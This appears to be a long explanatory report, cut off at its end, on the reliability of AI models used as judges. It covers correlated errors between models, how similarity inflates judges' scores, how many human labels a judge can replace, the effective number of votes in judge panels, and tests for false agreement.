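A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would. Negative values mean they agree less often, and the maximum is 1.

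Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. The table shows one way they could reach 76% agreement.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent models | These two models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |
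| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 4 |
| Total agreement | 65.3 | 76 |

Suppose one of these models judges the other by working out its own answers and comparing them with the other model's. The judge accepts 6 of the other model's 20 wrong answers and gives it a score of 76%. An independent system with the same 80% accuracy would get only 65% from this judge.

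An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways count as identical. CAPA counts answers as agreement only when they match. It also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that lean 51 to 49 towards opposite options count as very similar.

CAPA assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If one option is a common misconception, two models with unrelated training may both choose it, and CAPA will make them look related. This matters for research into why models err together. It matters less for choosing a judge, because a judge that shares the misconception will accept the wrong answer whatever the cause.

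### How similarity changes the score

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges give better marks to systems similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They measured similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

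Every judge tended to give higher scores to systems more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a weak system tends to be wrong more often and less similar to a good judge. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice questions (41% compared with 51%).

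The experiment does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. For that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But if a judge marks by comparing answers, as in the table above, some of the effect follows from arithmetic:

judged score = true score + wrong answers the judge shares − right answers the judge gets wrong

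In the example, this is 80 + 6 − 10 = 76. A weak system makes many mistakes that the judge can share, while a strong one is often right where the judge is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports this pattern in tests that used leading models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially related models, and underestimated that of more accurate ones.

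The same study measured how often models share mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

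Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and each system it marks gets those 80 right and some of the other 20. Each question has only one wrong answer, so on those 20 the judge accepts every mistake and rejects every correct answer. The more questions a system gets right, the lower the judge scores it.

| System | True score | Score from the judge |
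|---|---|---|
| Right on the judge's 80 and 5 more | 85% | 95% |
| Right on the judge's 80 and 10 more | 90% | 90% |
| Right on everything | 100% | 80% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking always reverses in this situation. Real models are not so neatly nested, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a standard benchmark, still ranked that benchmark's ten best models badly out of order when used as a judge.

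### Whether newer models still share mistakes

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same, even after controlling for whether models came from the same company or had the same architecture. If this trend continued, better judges would also be less independent. But the models in both studies are now several generations old.

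Models from different developers still made correlated errors in 2026. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU-Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.402 within a family and 0.380 between families, so changing developer made almost no difference. The gap was larger on an easier mix of subjects, where the correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 between them.

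Chen also tested a larger group of 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model based on the correlations between every pair of models. Some of the 17 might have faulty answer keys, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. On the rest, no judge from the group would have supplied the right answer.

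These figures do not show whether errors are still converging. They describe one collection of models at one time, and correlation between errors is a different measure from CAPA or the share of matching wrong answers. Settling the question would require applying one measure to successive generations of models on the same kind of questions. The analysis would also need to account for how hard the questions are, because better models fail mostly on hard questions, where other models are likely to fail too.

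Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, allow for question difficulty when measuring shared errors. For each pair of models, they estimate how often both would fail on questions of a given difficulty if their errors were independent. They count the joint failures beyond that estimate, giving more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Among 18 models from six families, judges that shared more of these extra failures with a system were also more likely to approve its wrong answers. The correlation was 0.51 on MMLU-Pro questions not used to measure the overlap, and 0.44 on mathematics problems.

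Choosing a judge from another model family may help, but not reliably. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36 for one type of probe). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for that type of probe, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%, and for another type it was higher, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An evaluator therefore learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

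### How many human labels a judge can replace

Even a biased judge can be useful if the evaluator knows how large the bias is. Suppose the tax developer expands its test to 5,000 questions. An AI judge marks every answer, and a lawyer marks a random 200.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer says right | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| Lawyer says wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

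The judge accepts 89% of this sample and the lawyer accepts 85%, so the judge's rate is 4 points too high. If the judge accepts 90% of the other 4,800 answers, the corrected score is 86%. This method, called *prediction-powered inference*, removes the judge's bias on average, but the lawyer's sample limits how precise the correction can be.

In this example, the judge adds very little. It agrees with the lawyer on 84% of answers, while a judge that accepted everything would agree on 85%. The simple correction gives a less precise estimate than the lawyer's sample alone. A better version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the lawyer's poorly. With the best possible weighting, the estimate is about as precise as one from 219 lawyer-marked answers, so the judge's 4,800 extra verdicts add only about as much precision as 19 more from the lawyer.

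Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than 1/(1 − r²) times their number, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example, r² is 0.09. When the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge would then still need at least 500 with one, however many AI verdicts they collect.

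This limit matters most for the newest systems, which are often better than any available judge. In the researchers' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge can save more human labels if checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a proof that a simple program can help verify. With prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make each human label worth up to four used without the judge.

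Other methods also need human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and accounts for the uncertainty in those rates when testing a claim about the system. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic trade-off between the imprecise estimate from a small human sample alone and the biased estimate from AI verdicts alone.

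The evaluator has to repeat the calibration for each system. A judge that accepts 20% of one system's wrong answers may accept 40% of another's because the second system's mistakes are more like the judge's own. If the evaluator applied the first system's correction to the second, the second would score too high compared with the first.

### Testing candidate judges

The most useful test of a judge is to have it grade answers from the system that are already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the tax developer tries three judges on 200 answers, and the lawyer has found 160 of them right and 40 wrong.

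| Candidate judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Right answers rejected (of 160) | Score given (true score 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model from the system's own family | 16 | 4 | 86% |
| Model from another company | 10 | 6 | 82% |
| Older model from a third company | 14 | 14 | 80% |

The third judge gives exactly the right score only because its two kinds of mistakes cancel out. If another system got 90% of questions right and the judges kept the same error rates, the third judge would give it 86% and the second 89%. The second judge is therefore the best choice of the three, even though its score for the first system is 2 points too high.

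If one judge accepts 16 of 40 wrong answers and another accepts 10, the difference could still be due to chance. With 200 wrong answers and the same rates, it would be clear. The developer can collect more wrong answers from earlier versions of the system, although newer versions may make different mistakes. These extra answers can be used to compare judges but not to estimate the system's score, which requires a random sample. The developer should also use different labelled answers for choosing the judge and for correcting its scores, because the best judge's result on one sample is probably slightly inflated by chance.

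If the developer has too many candidates to test this way, it can first narrow them down without labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the answers of 38 models to ordinary chat prompts compress together, after allowing for their length and the characters they use. Answers with more structure in common compress better as a pair. On all ten benchmarks in the study, models whose answers had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, even when they were equally capable and their answers had similar meanings. The average correlation was only −0.22, so this method can suggest which judges to try first but cannot replace a test on labelled answers.

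The developer should publish the result with the judge's exact version and any known links between the judge and the system, including whether the judge's model family supplied training data. It should always report how many right answers the judge rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted, and it should add CAPA if both models answered questions with fixed options. It should also publish the score from the lawyer's random sample next to the judge's score, with a margin of error for each. These disclosures are also useful when the evaluator uses a panel of judges, or an AI resolver that decides whether another model's predictions came true.

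## Counting how many independent votes a panel of AI judges gives

An evaluator who does not trust any single AI judge can have several judges mark the same answers and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine can give almost nine independent votes or hardly more than one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. An odd number of jurors, M, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and their votes are conditionally independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

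P = Σ [M! / (j!(M − j)!)] × p^j × (1 − p)^(M − j), summed over every j from (M + 1)/2 to M

Each term is the probability that exactly j jurors are right, and the sum covers every j that makes a majority. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the jury grows. When each juror is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three jurors and 98.0% with nine. If p is below one half, a larger jury does worse. With nine jurors who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

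AI judges are usually better than chance, but their votes are not independent. If nine judges with 80% accuracy made exactly the same mistakes, their majority would be right 80% of the time and eight of them would add nothing. Real panels fall between that 80% and the 98% that nine independent judges would reach, and the evaluator needs a way to tell where.

### Phi and Kish's formula

The usual measure starts with a list for each judge, with a 1 for every item the judge got wrong and a 0 for every other item. The *phi coefficient* of two judges is the correlation between their lists. It is the same correlation that appeared as ρ in the formula for two checkers. If the judges' error rates are p₁ and p₂,

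φ = (share of items both get wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each mark 40 of 200 answers wrongly, and both are wrong on 20 of the same answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about 8. The phi correlation between their mistakes is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. Phi depends only on whether two judges fail on the same item, while CAPA also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. This difference disappears when judges only mark answers right or wrong, because each item then has only one possible wrong mark.

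The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula that turns such correlations into an *effective number of judges*. For a panel of k judges,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean φ)

where the mean covers every pair. Kish's problem was that interviewing ten neighbours teaches a researcher less than interviewing ten strangers.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If N judges are each right with probability p and the mean correlation is ρ, the variance of the share of judges who are right is p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For n independent judges, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives Kish's formula.

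For nine judges with a mean phi of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the effective number of votes is 9/4.128 = 2.18. The table gives the effective number for other panels.

| Judges on the panel | Mean phi 0 | Mean phi 0.20 | Mean phi 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 |

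As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1 divided by the mean phi, so at a mean phi of 0.391, a panel of any size gives at most about 2.6 independent votes. Lowering the correlation raises the effective number far more than adding judges does. Three judges with a mean phi of 0.1 give 2.5 independent votes, more than the nine judges in the example.

The effective number measures redundancy and ignores accuracy. Nine coins have an effective number of nine.

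### Nine judges worth about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

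The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at those rates, 10,000 times per pair. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one.

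All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so they were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs where they were unanimous. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous pairs.

Kohli repeated the experiment on two other sets with 100 human labels per item and on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two answers.

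| Task | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

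Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The two OpenAI models had a phi of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 between families. The three pairs with the highest phi were all from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.564). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

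Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the randomness setting left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised mean phi to 0.456, lowered the effective number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, so extra reasoning can evidently lead different models to the same mistake.

### Testing Kohli's result

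The models in Kohli's study are now several generations old, but the newer models in Chen's study still had a mean error correlation of 0.38 between families. Nine judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.2 independent votes. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 have less correlated errors is an open question.

A larger panel does no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three sources of human-labelled items. By Kish's formula, the panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

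The answer key is a more serious problem. It treats the most common human answer as correct, but Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on those the most common answer may be wrong. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which looks the same as a shared error. Suppose the judges are independent, each errs on 10% of yes-or-no items, and the key is wrong on 10% of them. Each judge then appears to err on 18% of the items, and two judges appear to err together on 9%. Phi is then 0.39, so errors in the key alone could produce a figure like Kohli's.

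Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the correlation between judges. They should be rare among the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, yet the effective number of votes there was still only 2.67. On RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a vote among 100 people, it was 1.99. The RewardBench result is weaker evidence, though, because very few wrong labels are needed to make an accurate panel's errors look correlated. Independent judges with a true error rate of 5% would show a phi of 0.33 if 3% of the labels were wrong.

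The prediction of 94% is also too high a standard. Kohli's simulation sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty and treated all pairs within a level as equally hard. Real items vary much more, and even judges with unrelated training would tend to fail together on the hardest ones. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the 22-point gap with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard, so a better measure might explain more. Whatever the cause, an evaluator deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel faces an error rate of 9.1%.

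Kohli also reports that human panels give between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 on record, which treats the people as interchangeable. If the same ten people labeled every item, they might share habits that the random draw hides, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The count also depends on what the panel is for. If the aim is to reproduce the full spread of human answers, not just the most common one, Li and colleagues estimate that their 32 judges are about as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from the human answers are, gives 4.2 to 6.5. All three counts are far below 32, and by the second measure, doubling the panel to 64 would add about 0.1 to the count.

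### When pooling has helped

Other studies have found that panels work well. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the standard judge, with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

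| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat its own best member on two of the three sets, though by tiny margins of 0.014 and 0.004. Kohli plays down the panel's success, arguing that the comparison is with the average judge, but the results list every member. Much of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

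The judges in this study also had a reference answer to compare with, so they depended less on their own knowledge, where shared errors do most harm. Single judges tended to overrate their own answers, and averaging over three model families diluted this bias, an advantage that an effective number of votes does not capture. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for numerical estimates, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. Pooling 30 answers, ten from each model, cut the error on that question from 109.5% to 72.1%, the study's largest reduction in percentage points.

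Some reduction in error is almost guaranteed, because the average of several guesses can't be further from the truth than the guesses are on average. If the truth is 100, guesses of 80 and 130 are off by 20 and 30, but their average is off by only 5. Guesses of 120 and 130 average 125, which is off by 25, so averaging gains nothing when the errors are in the same direction. Yes-or-no marks on the same item can't err in opposite directions, so their errors can't cancel.

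The 37-point figure also compares the pool with the average single answer. On the subway question, Claude's single answers had an average error of 41.6%, so asking Claude once would usually have been more accurate than the pool of 30. But on a question about how much petrol a car uses in its lifetime, Claude's average error was 88%, and the pool's was 42%. The pool had a smaller error than every individual model's averaged answers on three of the eight questions.

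In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market. On 94 questions settled after every model's training cutoff, the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Douven then used 160 older questions to learn a weight for each model. The weighted forecast scored 0.241, better than the plain average and every individual model.

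Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which accounts for most of that improvement from 0.313. The weighted forecast beat that score by only 0.009, which means little on 94 questions. The weighting did add some information, however. The weighted forecast ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, while the plain average did so 50% of the time, which is chance. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), but more accurate models did not (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation could still be a fluke.

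These results conflict with Kohli's less than they appear to, because "panels help" can mean that a panel beats the average judge or that it beats the best one. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of the sentence pairs on average, and their majority vote was 4.5 points better than that. It was only 0.2 points better than the best judge, and on the other three tasks the best judge beat the majority vote. An evaluator without labelled answers doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel is useful for reducing the risk of relying on a bad one. An evaluator with labels may do better by finding the best judge and using only that one.

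A panel can help even when all its members are the same model, provided they are given different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model in three setups, each with different examples and context, to identify who is speaking in recordings of council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each setup's errors were made by neither of the other two. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single setup.

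### Better ways of combining the votes

A plain majority vote uses no information about the judges, so a rule that does might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three such rules. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without labels. Accuracy weighting uses labels to give better judges more weight. The third rule uses labels to reduce the weight of judges whose errors overlap.

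The first two closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. The third closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. None of the three beat the best single judge on SNLI, AlphaNLI or RewardBench. Kohli concludes that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel that contains about two.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports much larger gains. An Ising model is a tool from physics, originally for magnets whose particles influence their neighbours. Here it describes how likely each pattern of votes is, using one number for each judge's own tendency and one for each pair's tendency to vote yes together. Let J be 1 for a judge who votes yes and 0 for one who votes no. The log-odds that the true answer is yes are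 then

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

with one weight a for each judge and one weight b for each pair. If two judges are equally entangled whether the true answer is yes or no, their b is zero. What remains is a weighted vote, but with weights and a threshold that allow for redundancy.

The b terms matter when agreement itself depends on the truth. In an extreme case, simplified from one of the paper's theorems, nine judges vote by coin toss. They all follow a single toss if the claim is true, and each tosses a separate coin if it is false. Each judge is right half the time, and so is the majority. But all nine votes always match when the claim is true and match only 2 times in 512 when it is false, so a rule that calls the claim true whenever the votes all match, whichever way they went, is almost never wrong.

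The researchers tested ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks and fitted the models without using any labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both answers | Ising model, separate dependence for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
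| Is a summary accurate? | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

On the first task, accuracy rose from 0.820 with the weighted vote to 0.912, cutting errors by about half. Most of the gain came from the simpler Ising model.

Part of the disagreement with Kohli is about what an effective number means. Kish's formula describes an average that weights every vote equally. It doesn't limit what a better rule can learn from the full pattern of votes, as the example of the nine coin-tossing judges shows, so Kohli's conclusion goes further than the formula allows. Two of Kohli's three rules also ignore dependence, and the third had to rely on a correlation matrix that is easy to overfit.

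The tasks probably matter as well. Whether a passage answers a question is fairly objective, but the people who labelled Kohli's sentence pairs disagreed on many of them, and no way of counting votes can recover an answer that is itself in doubt. A lean shared by the judges may also be part of the explanation. About half of the summaries were accurate, and a plain majority vote was right on only 56% of them. This would be expected if most judges called nearly every summary accurate, or nearly every one inaccurate. A rule that moves the threshold can correct such a lean without new information from the judges.

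The biggest gap in the evidence is that the Ising-model results leave out the best single judge. Kohli's best judge beat every combination on three of four tasks, and one of the ten judges here might also have scored above 0.912. A direct test would be easy because Li and colleagues have published their 32 judges' votes. Someone could fit an Ising model to the votes on AlphaNLI, which has two possible answers, and compare the result with the majority vote and the best judge.

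The two studies also differ on whether a common developer matters. In the Ising models, judges from the same company were more entangled on toxic comments, with an average strength of 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 across them. On summaries, however, the two DeepSeek models were less entangled (0.098) than the average pair from different companies (0.111). Kohli found almost no difference between same-company and cross-company pairs. Kohli's measure, phi, counts all of the overlap between two judges, while the Ising strength counts only what remains after accounting for the other judges.

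If most judges share a mistake, a statistical model fitted without labels can treat the mistake as correct. The same can happen in any poll of AI models on questions nobody can check. On Kohli's main task, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, worse than a plain majority vote. An evaluator who uses such a method still needs labels to find out whether it worked.

### Measuring a panel

An evaluator can measure a panel in an afternoon once the labels exist.

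1. Draw a random sample of the system's answers and have a human expert mark them without seeing the judges' verdicts. Kohli's estimate settled down at 200 to 300 items.
2. Make an error table with a row for each answer and a column for each judge, and enter a 1 wherever the judge disagrees with the expert.
3. Calculate phi for every pair of columns, take the mean and apply Kish's formula.
4. To get an interval, draw rows from the table at random, with repeats, until the new table is as long as the old one, and recalculate. Do this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
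5. Compare the panel's accuracy with that of its best member. As when choosing a single judge, pick the best member on one half of the sample and make the comparison on the other half.

Kohli's interval for the number of independent votes, based on 1,000 items, runs from 2.07 to 2.31. With 250 items it would be about twice as wide, from roughly 1.9 to 2.4, which is still narrow enough to show that the nine judges give fewer than nine independent votes. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items, and a different set of judges could give a different number.

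Step 3 is worth repeating separately for right and wrong answers, because a single average can hide a difference between them. In the summary task, the judges were nearly independent on bad summaries and strongly entangled on good ones. Wrong answers matter more in most evaluations, because each one the panel accepts inflates the score.

Suppose the tax developer has 100 answers the lawyer has marked wrong, and tries two panels of three judges. The first panel has judges A, B and C, which each accept 20 of the wrong answers, but A and B mostly accept the same ones. The second panel replaces B with judge D, which is worse and accepts 25, but these are mostly different from the ones A and C accept.

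| | Judges A, B and C | Judges A, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by each judge | 20, 20 and 20 | 20, 20 and 25 |
| Both accepted, for each pair | 14, 8 and 8 | 8, 7 and 6 |
| Mean phi | 0.375 | 0.14 |
| Effective number | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| All three accepted | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong answers the majority accepts | 16 | 13 |

Replacing B with the less accurate D improves the panel. Three independent judges as good as A, B and C would accept about 10 wrong answers. The difference between 16 and 13 could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The developer should also check that D does not reject many right answers.

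Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. On all four sets of items, some replacement made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the search used the same items to score several thousand panels and pick the best.

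Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. This rule is misleading because the ratio of effective votes to judges falls as the panel grows. At a mean phi of 0.391, a panel of three judges has 1.7 effective votes and passes, while a panel of nine has 2.2 and fails, even though it provides more information. Evaluators should report the effective number itself, along with the measured accuracy of the panel and of its best judge.

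They should also report how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, since no formula reliably gives this rate. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items and 36.9% of the rest. Sending every split decision to human graders would have let them check 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have required them to review 681 of the 1,000 items. All nine judges agreed on the other 29 mistakes, so only a random check of the unanimous verdicts could have found them.

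## Testing whether agreement between models says anything about the truth

*False agreement* is agreement between models that comes from shared priors rather than evidence about the question. Researchers have exposed it by asking questions with no answer, rewriting a familiar problem in unfamiliar terms, and comparing models with people.

### Questions without an answer

If a question has no right answer, knowledge can't explain why models agree on it. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one.

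They used Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance mentioned earlier:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the sum, over all answers, of the product of the two raters' frequencies for each answer. Two models that each choose every letter a quarter of the time have an expected agreement of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. CAPA wouldn't work here, because it needs the models' accuracies and no answer is correct.

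Kappa reached 0.35 for some pairs of models. If both models in such a pair used the four letters equally often, they would choose the same letter for 51% of the strings instead of the 25% expected by chance. The pattern was similar at the lowest randomness setting and at a much higher one. *Shared Imagination* (2024), an earlier study, reports a related effect in which models answering multiple-choice questions about things another model had made up picked the "right" option more often than they would by chance.

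Kappa does not detect one kind of false agreement. If two models each choose C 90% of the time regardless of the string, they agree on C for 81% of the strings, but their kappa is zero. Evaluators should therefore also report the raw agreement.

Such preferences also affect answers to real questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions in which each letter was correct equally often. GPT-4.1 mini chose D only about 16% of the time, whichever answer was there, and it gave the same answer in all three orders on only 35% of the questions. Giving each model its own random order prevents a shared preference for a position from looking like agreement on the answer.

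The tax developer could run a no-answer test on its judges by deleting the taxpayer's income from 200 questions, making the tax due impossible to work out, and requiring the judges to mark each answer right or wrong. If three judges each accept 70% of the answers independently, they will be unanimous on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of them. If they are unanimous on 80%, they share a habit unrelated to tax law.

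The developer can't use this test to measure how much of the agreement on ordinary questions is false, because judges that know the law may rarely fall back on the habit.

### Twenty-five answers instead of one

The random-string test was a side experiment in a larger study of whether voting makes models more truthful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took five open models, ranging from a small Gemma model to Qwen3-235B, and collected 25 answers per question from each. They combined the answers using five rules: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule explained below.

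No rule consistently beat a single answer, though each cost 25 times as much. Differences were small on most benchmarks, and the results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model, are typical.

| Yes-or-no questions | Number | Average single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (BoolQ) | 100 | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Common sense (Com2Sense) | 100 | 75.6% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
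| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 35 | 21.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| Events after the training cutoff | 100 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 52.0% |

Each voting result has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points with 100 questions, and a wider one with 35. The study can rule out a large, general benefit from voting, but it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the forecasting questions as their clearest test because no rule did better than chance on them. But the single answers were at chance too, and even fully independent voters who are each right half the time will have a majority that is right half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that shared errors made the vote fail. The models may have known nothing useful about the events.

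The study also reports that voting often amplifies shared misconceptions, but some of the evidence for this is doubtful. On the common-sense questions, majority voting apparently lowered the scores of three of the four models tested by more than 20 points each. A drop that large would require close splits on many questions, and on those questions the most common answer should often change in a new set of answers. Yet it changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers changed the randomness setting. The apparent drop may come from how the study scored the answers.

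### The surprisingly popular rule

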